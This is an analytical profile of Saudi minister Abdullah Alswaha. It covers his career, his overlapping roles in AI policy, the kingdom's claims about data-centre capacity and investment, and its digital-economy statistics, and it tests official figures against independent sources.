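# Abdullah Alswaha, Saudi Minister of Communications and Information Technology: Career and Positions on AI

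## Who is Abdullah Alswaha, and what does the minister control?

Abdullah bin Amer Alswaha is Saudi Arabia's Minister of Communications and Information Technology. He is an engineer who ran the Saudi business of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, before joining the government. King Salman appointed him minister in April 2017. The ministry, known as the MCIT, supervises telecommunications and information technology in the kingdom and writes policy for the sector. Alswaha also presents Saudi plans for artificial intelligence to foreign governments and companies. English-language sources also spell his name Al-Swaha and al-Sawahah.

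Most of these plans refer to Vision 2030, the programme the Saudi government launched in April 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. Alswaha announces many of them at LEAP, a technology conference the ministry has co-organised in Riyadh since 2022. LEAP opened its first foreign edition in Hong Kong in July 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia connects AI ecosystems between East and West, says minister* (2026).

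Alswaha remains in office. On 13 August 2026, King Salman reconstituted the Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and kept every minister, Arab News reported in *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The Cabinet's legal term is four years, which would end in August 2030. Alswaha was still speaking as minister on 9 November, according to a state news agency dispatch from Doha that Alyaum published as *السواحة* (2026).

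### From Cisco to the Cabinet

Alswaha has two bachelor's degrees, one from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Dhahran and one in computer science from the University of Washington in Seattle. The official MCIT biography, *Minister of Communications & Information Technology*, lists the first as electrical engineering, but *FaceOf*, a 2018 Arab News profile, lists it as computer science and communications engineering. Alswaha later attended executive courses at Harvard Business School.

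He joined Cisco in 2005 and rose through regional and operations management. Sources disagree about his final title there. The ministry and Arab News both write "chief executive officer" of Cisco Saudi Arabia, while Saudipedia's *Abdullah al-Sawahah* (2025), an encyclopedia entry that credits the ministry as a source, gives "General Manager and CEO". Cisco's documents from the time are the better evidence. Al-Swaha signed the invitation to a company event in Riyadh in May 2016 as "Managing Director of Saudi Arabia", and Cisco used the same title in a press release a month later.

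In February 2015 Cisco made another manager, Mohammed Alabbadi, its general manager for Saudi Arabia, according to Saudi Gazette's *Cisco installs new general manager for Saudi Arabia* (2015). Alswaha became managing director in May 2016 and a minister the following April. The ministry says Cisco "consolidated its position as the leading digitization partner" under his leadership, but that period lasted less than a year, and the ministry offers no market share or sales figure to support the claim.

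In June 2016, Alswaha and Cisco's two most senior executives met Mohammed bin Salman, then deputy crown prince, and Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding with the Saudi commerce ministry. Cisco (2016) described it as a framework for finding joint projects in national IT infrastructure, startups, research and education. The announcement gave no contract value or delivery dates. Cisco, which sells the equipment, estimated in it that digitisation could be worth $124.1 billion to Saudi Arabia over ten years. *Microsoft, Cisco to support digital transformation plan*, a report in the trade magazine MEED, confirms the agreement and mentions a parallel one with Microsoft to train young Saudis. The meeting shows that Alswaha had access to the future crown prince ten months before becoming minister, but the memorandum is weaker evidence that anything was built.

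Other items in the official record are harder to check. Alswaha founded Ubieva, an incubator for social enterprises, which according to the ministry launched the first mobile health app in the Middle East. Saudipedia repeats this but lists the ministry among its sources, so it is not independent confirmation. Saudipedia also says Alswaha advised several ministries, including defence, interior and health, from 2005 to 2010. He worked at Cisco in those years, and it is unclear whether the advising was separate work or part of Cisco's dealings with the ministries as customers. At least one of the awards Saudipedia lists, for best leader in the Middle East, came from Cisco.

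Between Cisco and the communications ministry, Alswaha held a government post that the ministry calls "Chief Digital Officer of the Kingdom". Arab News gives his title as director-general of the digital transformation office at the economy and planning ministry, with the task of speeding up Vision 2030 through digital infrastructure. The communications ministry credits him with leading efforts that included creating a national digital identity scheme, promoting open data and supporting digital entrepreneurs.

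The dates cast doubt on the credit given to Alswaha for the identity scheme. Cisco was still quoting him as its managing director on 24 June 2016. Unless he held both jobs at once, he was in the government post for ten months at most. It was probably less, because when Cisco named a new managing director in June 2017, Arab News reported that the newcomer was succeeding Alswaha, who had "recently" been made a minister. Ten months is enough time to start or redirect a national identity scheme, but very little time to create one.

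### The present posts

According to the ministry's biography, Alswaha chairs four bodies besides running the ministry:

- the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates the sector
- the Digital Government Authority, which regulates the state's online services
- the Saudi Space Agency
- NEO Space Group, a commercial space company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund

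He also sits on the boards of Humain, the AI company the PIF launched in May 2025; Alat, a PIF-owned manufacturer whose business includes AI hardware; NEOM, the development project in the north-west; the Misk Foundation; and King Saud University.

The biography is undated but must be later than May 2025, since it lists Humain. Saudipedia's October 2025 entry also says that Alswaha chairs the CST, the Digital Government Authority and the Space Agency. It adds two more chairs, at King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), a state research centre, and at the Research, Development and Innovation Authority. He became chairman of KACST in March 2021, according to Arab News' *Who's Who*. The ministry lists neither post, so it is unclear whether he still holds them. Its current list also omits two posts from the 2018 profile, the chairs of Saudi Post and of a national digitisation committee.

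The chair does not run these bodies day to day. The Digital Government Authority has its own governor, Ahmed Alsuwaiyan, who spoke for it in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Strengthen Resilience of Digital Services Against Risks* (2026). Haytham Al-Ohali, whose career has closely followed Alswaha's, is governor of the CST. He took over at Cisco Saudi Arabia in June 2017 and became Alswaha's vice minister a year later. MCIT's *Vice Minister At Ministry of Communications & Information Technology* confirms the Cisco post. In May 2025 he became acting governor of the CST while remaining vice minister.

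Two consecutive former heads of Cisco Saudi Arabia now run the ministry and the regulator, and Cisco still does business in the kingdom. In October 2025 Alswaha met Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, at a conference to discuss the company's Saudi projects, according to MCIT's *Saudi Minister of Communications Meets with Cisco, Oracle Chiefs* (2025). When Cisco announced an AI infrastructure initiative with Humain that year, Alswaha thanked the company in the announcement for its "continued partnership". Courting technology companies is part of the minister's job, and he met one of Oracle's chief executives at the same conference, so these contacts are not evidence of favouritism. The history is still relevant when Alswaha praises a Cisco project.

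### Who decides what on AI

No single Saudi body runs AI policy. Mohammed bin Salman has the widest reach. As prime minister he chairs the Cabinet, and he also chairs the PIF, which pays for much of the AI programme. Humain is the company meant to carry out that programme. He announced it himself and became its chairman, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025).

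The ministry sets policy and draws up plans for communications and IT. Through the CST, Alswaha also influences the rules that operators and cloud companies must follow. The CST drafted a law on foreign data held in the kingdom, but Saudi laws need the Cabinet's approval and a royal decree.

Rules for AI itself come largely from the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which is separate from the ministry. In September 2026 SDAIA issued the National AI Risk Management Framework, a common method for government agencies and companies to identify, assess, treat and monitor the risks of AI systems. Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported that SDAIA developed it. When Alswaha speaks abroad about safe or trustworthy AI, he is partly describing SDAIA's work.

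The PIF and Humain hold the money and the computing infrastructure. In its launch statement, filed with the US Justice Department as a foreign-agent filing, PIF (2025) announced that Humain would operate and invest across the whole AI value chain, which covers data centres, cloud services and AI models, including Arabic ones. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain and the PIF kept 51%, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The cash is due during 2026, and Aramco is also transferring computing and AI assets. The two shareholders control Humain's budget and will oversee its growth plans together, the latter according to their joint statement in Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). Alswaha has one seat on Humain's board.

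| Body | Part in AI policy | Alswaha's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, under the crown prince | Approves laws and national policy | Member |
| MCIT | Sets policy and plans for communications and IT | Minister |
| CST | Regulates telecoms, space and technology, including cloud services | Chair |
| Digital Government Authority | Regulates the state's digital services | Chair |
| SDAIA | Wrote the national framework for AI risk | None in the ministry's biography |
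| PIF | Owns 51% of Humain | None in the ministry's biography |
| Humain | Builds data centres, cloud services and models | Board member |

Alswaha can therefore largely keep his promises about sector policy, the CST's regulations, standards for online government services and the ministry's own programmes. When he promises data-centre capacity, he is announcing other people's commitments, and delivery depends on Humain's management, capital from the PIF and Aramco, electricity and, for the most advanced chips, American export controls.

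He plays a real part in the diplomacy around those undertakings, though this does not require the power to commit the PIF's money. At Davos he met David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office, to discuss cooperation on AI policy and technology, Okaz reported. In July 2026 he held talks in South Korea with ministers and the heads of investment and technology firms, according to Arab News' *Saudi tech minister discusses AI, investment partnerships in South Korea* (2026).

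In August 2026, Alswaha called the support of the king and the crown prince instrumental in the sector's success (Arab News, *Communications minister*, 2026). The remark fits the distribution of power described above, but Saudi ministers routinely speak this way, so it is weak evidence about any particular decision.

### Regulator and board member

Alswaha chairs the CST, which regulates cloud computing, and sits on the board of Humain, which sells cloud services and data-centre capacity. A common principle in the governance of state-owned companies is that whoever regulates a market should not also help direct a company competing in it. Registration requirements, rules on where data must be stored and the handling of complaints can all favour one provider over another, and a board member has a duty to promote his company's success.

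Alswaha's overlapping roles matter most to foreign companies. At the October 2025 meeting, he and Oracle's Mike Sicilia discussed data centres and cloud platforms in Saudi Arabia, which Humain also provides. A company in Oracle's position is negotiating with a minister who chairs its regulator and helps direct Humain, a potential rival or partner.

The CST's governor, Al-Ohali, is also the vice minister, so he works under Alswaha in both jobs. This limits the distance that a governor who handles daily business would normally put between the chair and individual decisions. Al-Ohali also accompanied the minister to South Korea on a trip whose subjects included technology investment. A regulator who travels with an investment delegation may learn a good deal about the industry, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether he is promoting the industry or supervising it.

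Alswaha's roles overlap more clearly at NEO Space Group, although this has received less attention. He chairs the company, the commission that regulates its sector, and the Saudi Space Agency.

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Humain belongs to the state, directly through the PIF and indirectly through Aramco, so a minister on its board can represent public policy and need not have a private interest in the outcome. A country trying to build an industry quickly may also want the same people to settle the rules, the networks and the investment plan together. This argument is strongest while Humain is mainly building capacity nobody else would build. It weakens as foreign cloud companies invest alongside Humain, because they need to believe the CST will treat them as it treats Humain.

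Removing Alswaha from Humain's board would not separate the government's regulatory and commercial roles, because the crown prince chairs the Cabinet, the PIF and, since its launch, Humain. A competitor would benefit more from a rule requiring the CST's chair and governor to recuse themselves from decisions affecting companies they help to direct, together with published reasons for those decisions. The ministry's biography lists Alswaha's CST and Humain posts but does not explain how he keeps the two roles separate.

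## What does Alswaha mean by a global AI hub, and how much of it exists?

Alswaha uses "global AI hub" mainly to mean a country that supplies the rest of the world with compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. He also means a place where foreign companies try out new technology, and a link between Asian and Western firms. In July 2026, Saudi Arabia's operating data centres could draw 467 megawatts (MW) of electrical power by the ministry's count, and the country planned to reach 3,000 MW by 2030.

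### The computing gap

Alswaha made the case on two panels at Davos in January 2026. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers the first two steps of his argument, and MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Is the World's Ideal Partner to Bridge Computing Gap* (2026) covers the other two:

1. Human progress depends on building infrastructure at scale. Energy was the central resource of the 20th century, and computing power is that of the 21st.
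2. The old energy gap has therefore become a "computing gap": the world wants more compute than it has.
3. Saudi Arabia has plenty of energy, capital and land, and it plans for the long term.
4. This makes the kingdom the ideal partner to close the gap.

The ministry published summaries, not transcripts, and neither summary gives the size of the gap. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia 'ideal partner' in shaping next wave of intelligent age* (2026) quotes Alswaha directly as saying that the kingdom wants to be a "testbed" for innovators and investors.

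The shortage is real, but Saudi Arabia has only some of what is lacking. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reports that OpenAI paused a British data-centre project over electricity prices. Elon Musk's xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines because it cannot get clean power fast enough. A country with spare electricity could help both. But the article also describes a global shortage of chips and memory, and a new data centre in Riyadh competes with every other one for them.

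The comparison with energy is also imperfect because Saudi Arabia produces its own oil but has to import its AI chips and replace them as they age.

Alswaha later changed the list of ingredients. MCIT's *Communications Minister at LEAP East* (2026) reports that he told the Hong Kong event in July 2026 that the kingdom combines compute, customers and capital. He repeated those three at LEAP in Riyadh on 31 August and added energy, chips, infrastructure and advanced models, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia advancing steadily toward AI leadership, says minister* (2026). The July claim was stronger than the one he made at Davos, because it treated compute as something the kingdom already had rather than something its energy and land would produce.

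In the Hong Kong speech, Alswaha also presented Saudi Arabia as the hub connecting East and West. As support, he cited the size of the Asian market and named three Chinese companies, ByteDance, Lenovo and Tencent, that he said were already investing in the kingdom. The hub claim is plausible as a description of business ties.

The term "global AI hub" is less secure as a description of the kingdom's networks. Undersea cables from Asia reach its coasts through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that both waterways were in active conflict zones in March 2026. Doug Madory of the network analysis firm Kentik said he knew of no earlier time when both had closed at once.

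### What energy and land do not supply

Independent analysts accept much of the argument. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) names capital, energy and geography as the Gulf's lasting advantages. Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, cites conversations with Gulf officials and writes sympathetically about their plans.

His point about geography concerns delay. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The shorter delay matters for services such as live voice conversation but much less when a model works on a task for several minutes, so it favours the Gulf only for some kinds of AI work.

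The Gulf's advantage in energy prices depends on which region it is compared with. The Next Web puts industrial electricity in Gulf markets at about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour before the war, against $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. It also reports that industrial power costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States. If British prices fall within that European range, American power costs less than $0.10. The Gulf would then have a clear price advantage over Europe but none over the United States, where OpenAI and xAI are based.

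Capital is the firmest of the three. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt of compute costs $30 billion to $50 billion and argues that sovereign funds can wait decades for a return, while American technology companies answer to shareholders every quarter.

A hub needs several things besides energy, land and capital, and the first is chips. Alswaha told the Hong Kong audience that the East makes 90% of advanced chips. Exports of the best American designs need US government approval.

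The hub also needs skilled staff. Microsoft says it has helped 1.6 million people in Saudi Arabia acquire digital and AI skills, but that count includes students, educators and other professionals, so it is a poor measure of how many engineers could run a gigawatt-scale data centre.

The evidence for foreign customers is also thin. Of the three companies Alswaha named in Hong Kong, Lenovo is building a factory, and Tencent has pledged a cloud region, which would make it a seller of compute. American cloud companies are coming partly to serve Saudi customers. Microsoft (2026) advertises its new data centres as a way for government and private organisations to keep their data in the kingdom. Serving these customers makes Saudi Arabia a large national market more than a supplier to the world.

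### The war and the data centres

Security is the condition that changed most in 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reported that in July Iran said it had again targeted AWS infrastructure in Bahrain.

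The war slowed new investment decisions. Three months into it, the head of Pure Data Center Group said the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East, and a partner at the law firm BCLP said others were taking longer to decide. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said the conflict had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf". The Next Web, which collected these views, expects future data centres to cost more and take longer to build because of insurance, physical protection and disrupted supplies.

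Soliman is more optimistic. He counts 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones that Iran launched up to 6 May, of which the defenders stopped about 94–95%, and concludes that Gulf states can defend their data centres. But about 400 still got through, and a cloud company cares more about whether one hits its data centre than about the average interception rate.

Projects already under way held up better. Microsoft and AWS confirmed their Saudi opening dates at the end of August, six months after the first strikes. In September Microsoft was planning to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026).

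The war could even help Saudi Arabia at its neighbours' expense. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, an Iran specialist, told The New Arab that she expects investors to move from coastal sites near Iran to inland ones, with backup centres in Jordan and western Saudi Arabia. The kingdom has far more inland territory than Bahrain or the Emirates. But Microsoft's new cloud region is at Dammam, on the Gulf coast near Bahrain.

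### What the gigawatts measure

Alswaha's speeches mix figures for data centres, electricity and land, and press reports often confuse them. The ministry's account of his Hong Kong speech is the clearest.

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 467 MW | Data centres of all kinds, 47% of capacity in the Middle East and North Africa | Operating in July 2026 |
| 3 GW | Data centres | Planned for 2030 |
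| 6.9 GW | Data centres, including the 3 GW | Planned for 2034 |
| 12.8 GW | Electricity supply that could support data centres | "Available" in July 2026 |
| Over 12 GW | Unclear, probably electricity | Press report of a 2030 aim |
| About 80 sq km | Land for AI infrastructure and computing centres | Press report of a 2030 aim |

The 12.8 GW figure is the most confusing. The ministry calls it "available power capacity", meaning electricity. *Alswaha* (Gad, 2026), a report for the business site Sharikat Mubasher, lists it straight after the data-centre targets as capacity "currently available", which makes it sound as though Saudi Arabia already had 27 times the data-centre capacity it operates.

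The last two rows come from MENA Startup Digest's *LEAP 2026 Opens in Riyadh with More Than $15B in Tech Investments* (2026), which credits the Saudi news site Akhbaar24. It also reports a goal of more than 20 connectivity cables by 2030. The ministry's account of the opening, *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (MCIT, 2026), contains none of these numbers. The 12 GW is probably the July electricity figure again, since 12 GW of data centres by 2030 would be four times the ministry's target for that year. The timing still conflicts, because the ministry described the power as available now, while the press report describes it as a goal for 2030.

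To reach its target of 3 GW of data centres by the end of 2030, Saudi Arabia would have to add about 560 MW a year from mid-2026, which is more each year than everything it now operates. At Soliman's prices, the additional 2.5 GW would cost roughly $75 billion to $125 billion, though ordinary data centres without AI chips cost less. Aramco's $2.6 billion of cash for Humain would pay for 50 to 90 MW at those prices. Loans and customers' payments would have to cover most of the rest.

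Soliman reports that one company, Humain, aims for 1.9 GW by 2030, which is three quarters of the targeted increase. Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh on which SDAIA started work in January 2026, would also contribute a large share. Its planned capacity of 480 MW would more than double what the country had in July, according to Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* (2026).

If Saudi Arabia's 467 MW is 47% of the regional total, the whole Middle East and North Africa has only about 1 GW of capacity. The UAE alone plans a 5 GW AI campus, and Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) calls the UAE the region's AI leader. Saudi Arabia's lead in total capacity could disappear when the first large Emirati sites open.

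### Adding up the LEAP deals

Each year the ministry publishes a total for the deals announced at LEAP. The figures for the first four editions come from MCIT's *From Riyadh to the World* (2026), and the latest comes from MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026).

| Edition | Ministry's total | Other figure in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.4 billion | |
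| 2023 | $9.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 2024 | $13.4 billion | $11.9 billion |
| 2025 | $14.9 billion | |
| 2026 | Nearly $15 billion | Over $15 billion, on the opening day |

The first four add up to $44.2 billion, which matches the ministry's total. With the lower figures for 2023 and 2024, they would come to $42.2 billion. The ministry may have added deals that companies announced after the opening day. In 2026, though, the total fell from "more than $15 billion" on the first day to "nearly $15 billion" at the close.

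All these totals are made up of promises, which differ in kind. The ministry's summary of LEAP 2026 includes a commitment of more than $4 billion from Adobe, the American software company. The deal gives over 27 million citizens and residents free use of two Adobe products for 12 months, and Adobe will develop an image model with Humain. Most of the $4 billion therefore seems to be the price of the software Adobe is giving away, not money for building data centres.

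The summary also lists the AWS cloud region, part of an investment of more than $5.3 billion that AWS first promised in 2024. If the ministry counted that money again in 2026, more than a third of that year's total had been announced before. Other items are closer to new construction, such as the $1.2 billion that Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi company, plans to spend on expanding its data centres to 192 MW. The ministry's review of the four earlier editions gives no figure for money spent, so individual pledges are a better way to judge how much of the hub exists.

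### Four pledges

**Microsoft's cloud region.** A cloud region is a group of data centres that serves customers in one area. Microsoft announced its Saudi region at LEAP in February 2023, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft to Launch Saudi Arabia East Cloud Region in November 2026*. By December 2024 it had finished construction on three sites and expected to open the region in 2026 (Microsoft, 2024). In February 2026 it narrowed the opening date to the fourth quarter (Microsoft, 2026), and at LEAP that August it narrowed the date again, to November.

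On 28 November, two days before the end of the month promised for the opening, Microsoft's public list still marked the region "coming soon", according to iFynx's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026). Microsoft had built the sites, but customers were still waiting to use them. iFynx, a software company that builds for Saudi clients, notes that such lists often change only on the day a region opens, so the listing does not prove a delay.

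Reports have also inflated the project's expected value. Al Majalla writes that it should contribute $44 billion to the Saudi economy, but Microsoft's statement attributes that sum to all business by Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers from 2027 to 2030. The new region would account for about 13.4% of it, or $5.9 billion. The estimate comes from a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research firm IDC.

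AWS announced its Saudi cloud region in March 2024 and says it will open in December 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reported at LEAP that the project was on schedule, and iFynx found no change in late November. AWS's Middle East manager told the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah that the region is part of more than $10.3 billion of capital investment in the kingdom (*أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية*, 2026).

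Other large foreign cloud providers already operate in Saudi Arabia. Oracle opened a cloud region in Jeddah in 2020 and later added another in Riyadh, and Google has run one in Dammam since November 2023.

At LEAP 2025, Lenovo and the PIF-owned manufacturer Alat confirmed a $2 billion investment in a Saudi manufacturing and technology centre and a regional headquarters in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Position as Regional, Global Hub for AI* (2025) lists the deal. At LEAP 2026, Lenovo showed the first laptop it had made in Saudi Arabia but did not name the model. Al Majalla reported that mass production of some products was due to begin later in 2026 at a 200,000-square-metre factory that should eventually make millions of computers and servers a year. The project is advancing but is still far from that output.

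**Groq and Aramco Digital.** Groq, an American company that designs chips for running AI models, and Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology arm, announced a $1.5 billion investment at LEAP 2025 to expand AI cloud computing. This is the hardest of the four to trace. The ministry's 2026 review of LEAP names seven companies that took part in the 2025 deals but leaves out Groq, although its deal was larger than most of theirs. The ministry's summary of LEAP 2026 does not mention Groq either. Being left out of a list of highlights is weak evidence that a project has stalled, but the ministry has reported no result to compare with the promise.

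State-owned Saudi companies are partners in both the Lenovo and the Groq deals. Asharq Al-Awsat's list does not show how much each side would pay, so it is unclear how much of the $3.5 billion is foreign money coming into the kingdom.

### What Humain has running

Humain has AI infrastructure in operation. On 31 August 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that a system using its own networking equipment and chips from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, was live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers there and abroad. This is a company statement, and Alswaha has ties to both Cisco and Humain, but it is more specific than most of the claims made at LEAP.

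Al Majalla's report of the launch doesn't give the system's size in megawatts or chips, so it is unclear how much of the 467 MW belongs to Humain. The three companies intend to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). These figures are maximums, so a much smaller project would also fit the plan. Humain and AWS also plan up to 50 MW by 2028 in what they call the kingdom's first AI Zone.

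Humain also makes software and devices. At LEAP 2026 it released M3, an Arabic language model trained on more than a trillion Arabic tokens, or pieces of text. Humain also presented a voice system for several Arabic dialects and a personal computer designed in Saudi Arabia, and it agreed with the American company Applied Intuition to put thousands of self-driving trucks on Saudi roads by 2030. M3 has open weights, so outsiders can already download and test it, but the trucks, like most of the gigawatts, are still only planned.

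## Do the figures support what Alswaha says about the digital economy and jobs?

Official statistics support Alswaha's claim that digital activity makes up about 16% of the Saudi economy, though most of that share comes from ordinary businesses that use digital technology. They do not support his figure of 522 billion Saudi riyals (SAR) for the size of the digital economy. His ministry's annual report gives a figure SAR 224 billion higher for the same year. His count of 410,000 technology jobs comes from the ministry, and foreigners hold about a third of those jobs.

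### The target

MCIT's *Digital Economy Policy* aims to raise the digital economy's share of gross domestic product (GDP) to a level "on par with other leading global economies". It sets no number or date and names no countries for comparison, so nobody could tell when the kingdom had reached the goal.

MCIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a 2025 target of SAR 745.9 billion for the digital economy's contribution to GDP, and a result of exactly the same amount. Economic results very rarely match their targets to the nearest hundred million riyals. The ministry may have entered the target as the result while waiting for a final figure, or set the target once it had an estimate. Either way, the match is poor evidence that the kingdom achieved what it had planned.

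The ministry wants Saudi Arabia to be among the world's top 20 digital economies by 2030 but does not name a ranking. The Swiss business school IMD placed the kingdom 22nd for digital competitiveness in 2025, up from 36th in 2021. That ranking measures how ready a country is to use digital technology, so a small country can do well in it.

Oxford Business Group's *ICT & AI* (2024) gives a more demanding target, a digital economy worth 19.2% of GDP by 2025. Neither the policy nor the ministry's list of 2025 indicators includes that figure. If it was an official target, the kingdom missed it by more than three percentage points. Press accounts of Alswaha's news conference on 30 August 2026 include results and rankings but no target for the digital economy.

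### What counts as digital

The 16% comes from the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT), the official statistics agency. GASTAT counts all activity that relies on digital inputs or is "significantly" enhanced by them. For the 2024 figure, it sampled 35,195 establishments, including every one with 50 or more employees, according to its *Methodology and Quality Report for the Digital Economy Statistics 2024* (2025). It estimated their digital value added, which is the value of what they produce minus the goods and services used up in producing it, and divided this by GDP.

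GASTAT and the ministry's annual report sort digital economy activity into the same three tiers. The 2024 shares come from GASTAT's *Digital economy’s share of Saudi Arabia’s GDP reaches 16.0% in 2024*, the 2023 shares from Saudi Gazette, and the examples from the annual report.

| Tier | Examples | Share of GDP, 2023 | Share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Hardware, software, telecoms and IT services | 2.6% | 2.7% |
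| Narrow | Sharing platforms, digital payments, digital identity | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Broad | Farming or health care that digital technology improves | 10.7% | 10.9% |
| Total | | 15.6% | 16.0% |

The broad tier makes up 68% of the total. Without it, the digital economy is 5.1% of GDP, and the technology industry in the everyday sense is 2.7%.

GASTAT follows United Nations guidelines here, and the broad tier is worth measuring, since a government may reasonably care more about productive hospitals and farms than about the number of software companies. But the tier depends on a judgement about when digital tools improve a business enough to count. It can also grow when ordinary companies modernise, even if the technology sector doesn't grow. The 16% is therefore decent evidence that Saudi businesses are adopting technology, but weak evidence that the kingdom is starting to produce it.

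The rise from 15.6% to 16.0% was small, and half of it came from the broad tier. Some of it could be sampling error.

*Saudi digital economy contributes 16% to GDP, ICT market hits $53bn* (Gad, April 2026) reports that the Vision 2030 annual report puts the share at 15.8% for 2025. MCIT's *Vision 2030 Achievements* gives 16% for the same year, probably by rounding. The 15.8% figure is slightly below GASTAT's figure for 2024, but it is not safe to compare the two because the 2025 figure is more likely to be an early estimate than a survey result. It was available by April 2026, while GASTAT's published series covers only 2022 to 2024 and the agency was still updating its 2024 methodology page on 30 December 2025.

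### SAR 522 billion or SAR 746 billion?

At the August news conference, Alswaha said the digital economy had grown by more than 75%, from under SAR 300 billion to SAR 522 billion, according to Ajel News' *Saudi digital economy grows to SAR 522 billion, telecoms minister says* (2026). Gad reported that he had given the same figure in dollars, $139 billion, in Hong Kong in July (the riyal is fixed at 3.75 to the dollar). Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia became a global AI economy player* (2026) attributes the numbers to an Ocean X report, which put the digital economy at SAR 297 billion in 2017 and SAR 522 billion, or about 16% of GDP, in 2025.

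The amount and the percentage are inconsistent. If SAR 522 billion were 15.8% of GDP, GDP would be about SAR 3.3 trillion. GASTAT put 2025 GDP at SAR 4.789 trillion in current prices, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *GASTAT*. SAR 522 billion is 10.9% of that total.

Earlier official statements have the same problem. HRDF, the state's Human Resources Development Fund, published an amount and a share that imply an even smaller economy, although it attributed them to the ICT sector. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.)

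| Source | Amount | Stated share of GDP | GDP this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRDF | SAR 464 billion | 15% | SAR 3.1 trillion |
| MCIT, April 2025 | SAR 495 billion | 15% | SAR 3.3 trillion |
| Arab News, for 2025 | SAR 522 billion | About 16% | SAR 3.3 trillion |
| MCIT's annual report, with the Vision 2030 share | SAR 745.9 billion | 15.8% | SAR 4.7 trillion |

Only the last row comes close to GASTAT's GDP. The choice of year cannot explain a gap of nearly SAR 1.5 trillion. The gap is wider if measured against the Vision 2030 annual report's figure for 2025 GDP, which GDN Online gives as SAR 4.9 trillion.

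Because the gap recurs, a smaller GDP base is a more likely cause than a one-off mistake. The calculation may have used GDP in constant prices, which strip out inflation, or GDP without oil. Non-oil GDP fits well. GDN Online reported it as $892 billion, or about SAR 3.35 trillion, and SAR 522 billion is 15.6% of that.

Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the broad tier for the whole digital economy, because the 10.9% that SAR 522 billion represents is also the broad tier's share in 2024. But GASTAT first ran its survey in 2022, so the 2017 figure that Alswaha uses for comparison cannot have come from it. Neither he nor the ministry has published the calculation, so the non-oil explanation remains a guess.

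The annual report's SAR 745.9 billion is the better figure for the digital economy's size because it comes to 15.6% of GASTAT's GDP figure, although its match with the target is suspicious. By that measure, Alswaha has been understating the digital economy in public, so deliberate exaggeration is unlikely. But he and his ministry are still using different figures for its size in the same year.

The growth claim is harder to check because no official series goes back to 2017. Okaz dates the 75% increase from the launch of Vision 2030 in 2016, while other accounts start in 2017. A rise from SAR 297 billion to SAR 522 billion over eight years is about 7.3% a year, but some of that growth is inflation if the amounts are in current prices.

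### The $199 billion figure

Some press reports of LEAP 2026 described the digital economy as growing from $118 billion to $199 billion. The second figure looks like a mistake, because the ministry values the Saudi ICT market, roughly what customers spend on telecoms and IT, at SAR 199 billion (about $53 billion). That total is for 2025 and consists of SAR 83.6 billion for telecoms and SAR 115.4 billion for IT.

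The ministry has confused dollars and riyals before. In April 2025 MCIT published a statement that valued the digital economy at "$495 billion" and the ICT market at "$180 billion". Another MCIT version of the statement gives both amounts in riyals. *180B SAR is the Size of the Communications and Technology Market*, from the regulator CST, gives the same ICT market figure for 2024, which confirms that riyals were correct. At $495 billion, the digital economy would have been more than a third of Saudi GDP.

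The reporters probably didn't confuse anything in the LEAP figure, though. The annual report gives SAR 745.9 billion, which converts to $198.9 billion and matches the LEAP figure in both amount and what it was supposed to measure. The starting figure of $118 billion is still unexplained. It converts to about SAR 443 billion, well above the SAR 297 billion that Ocean X gives for 2017.

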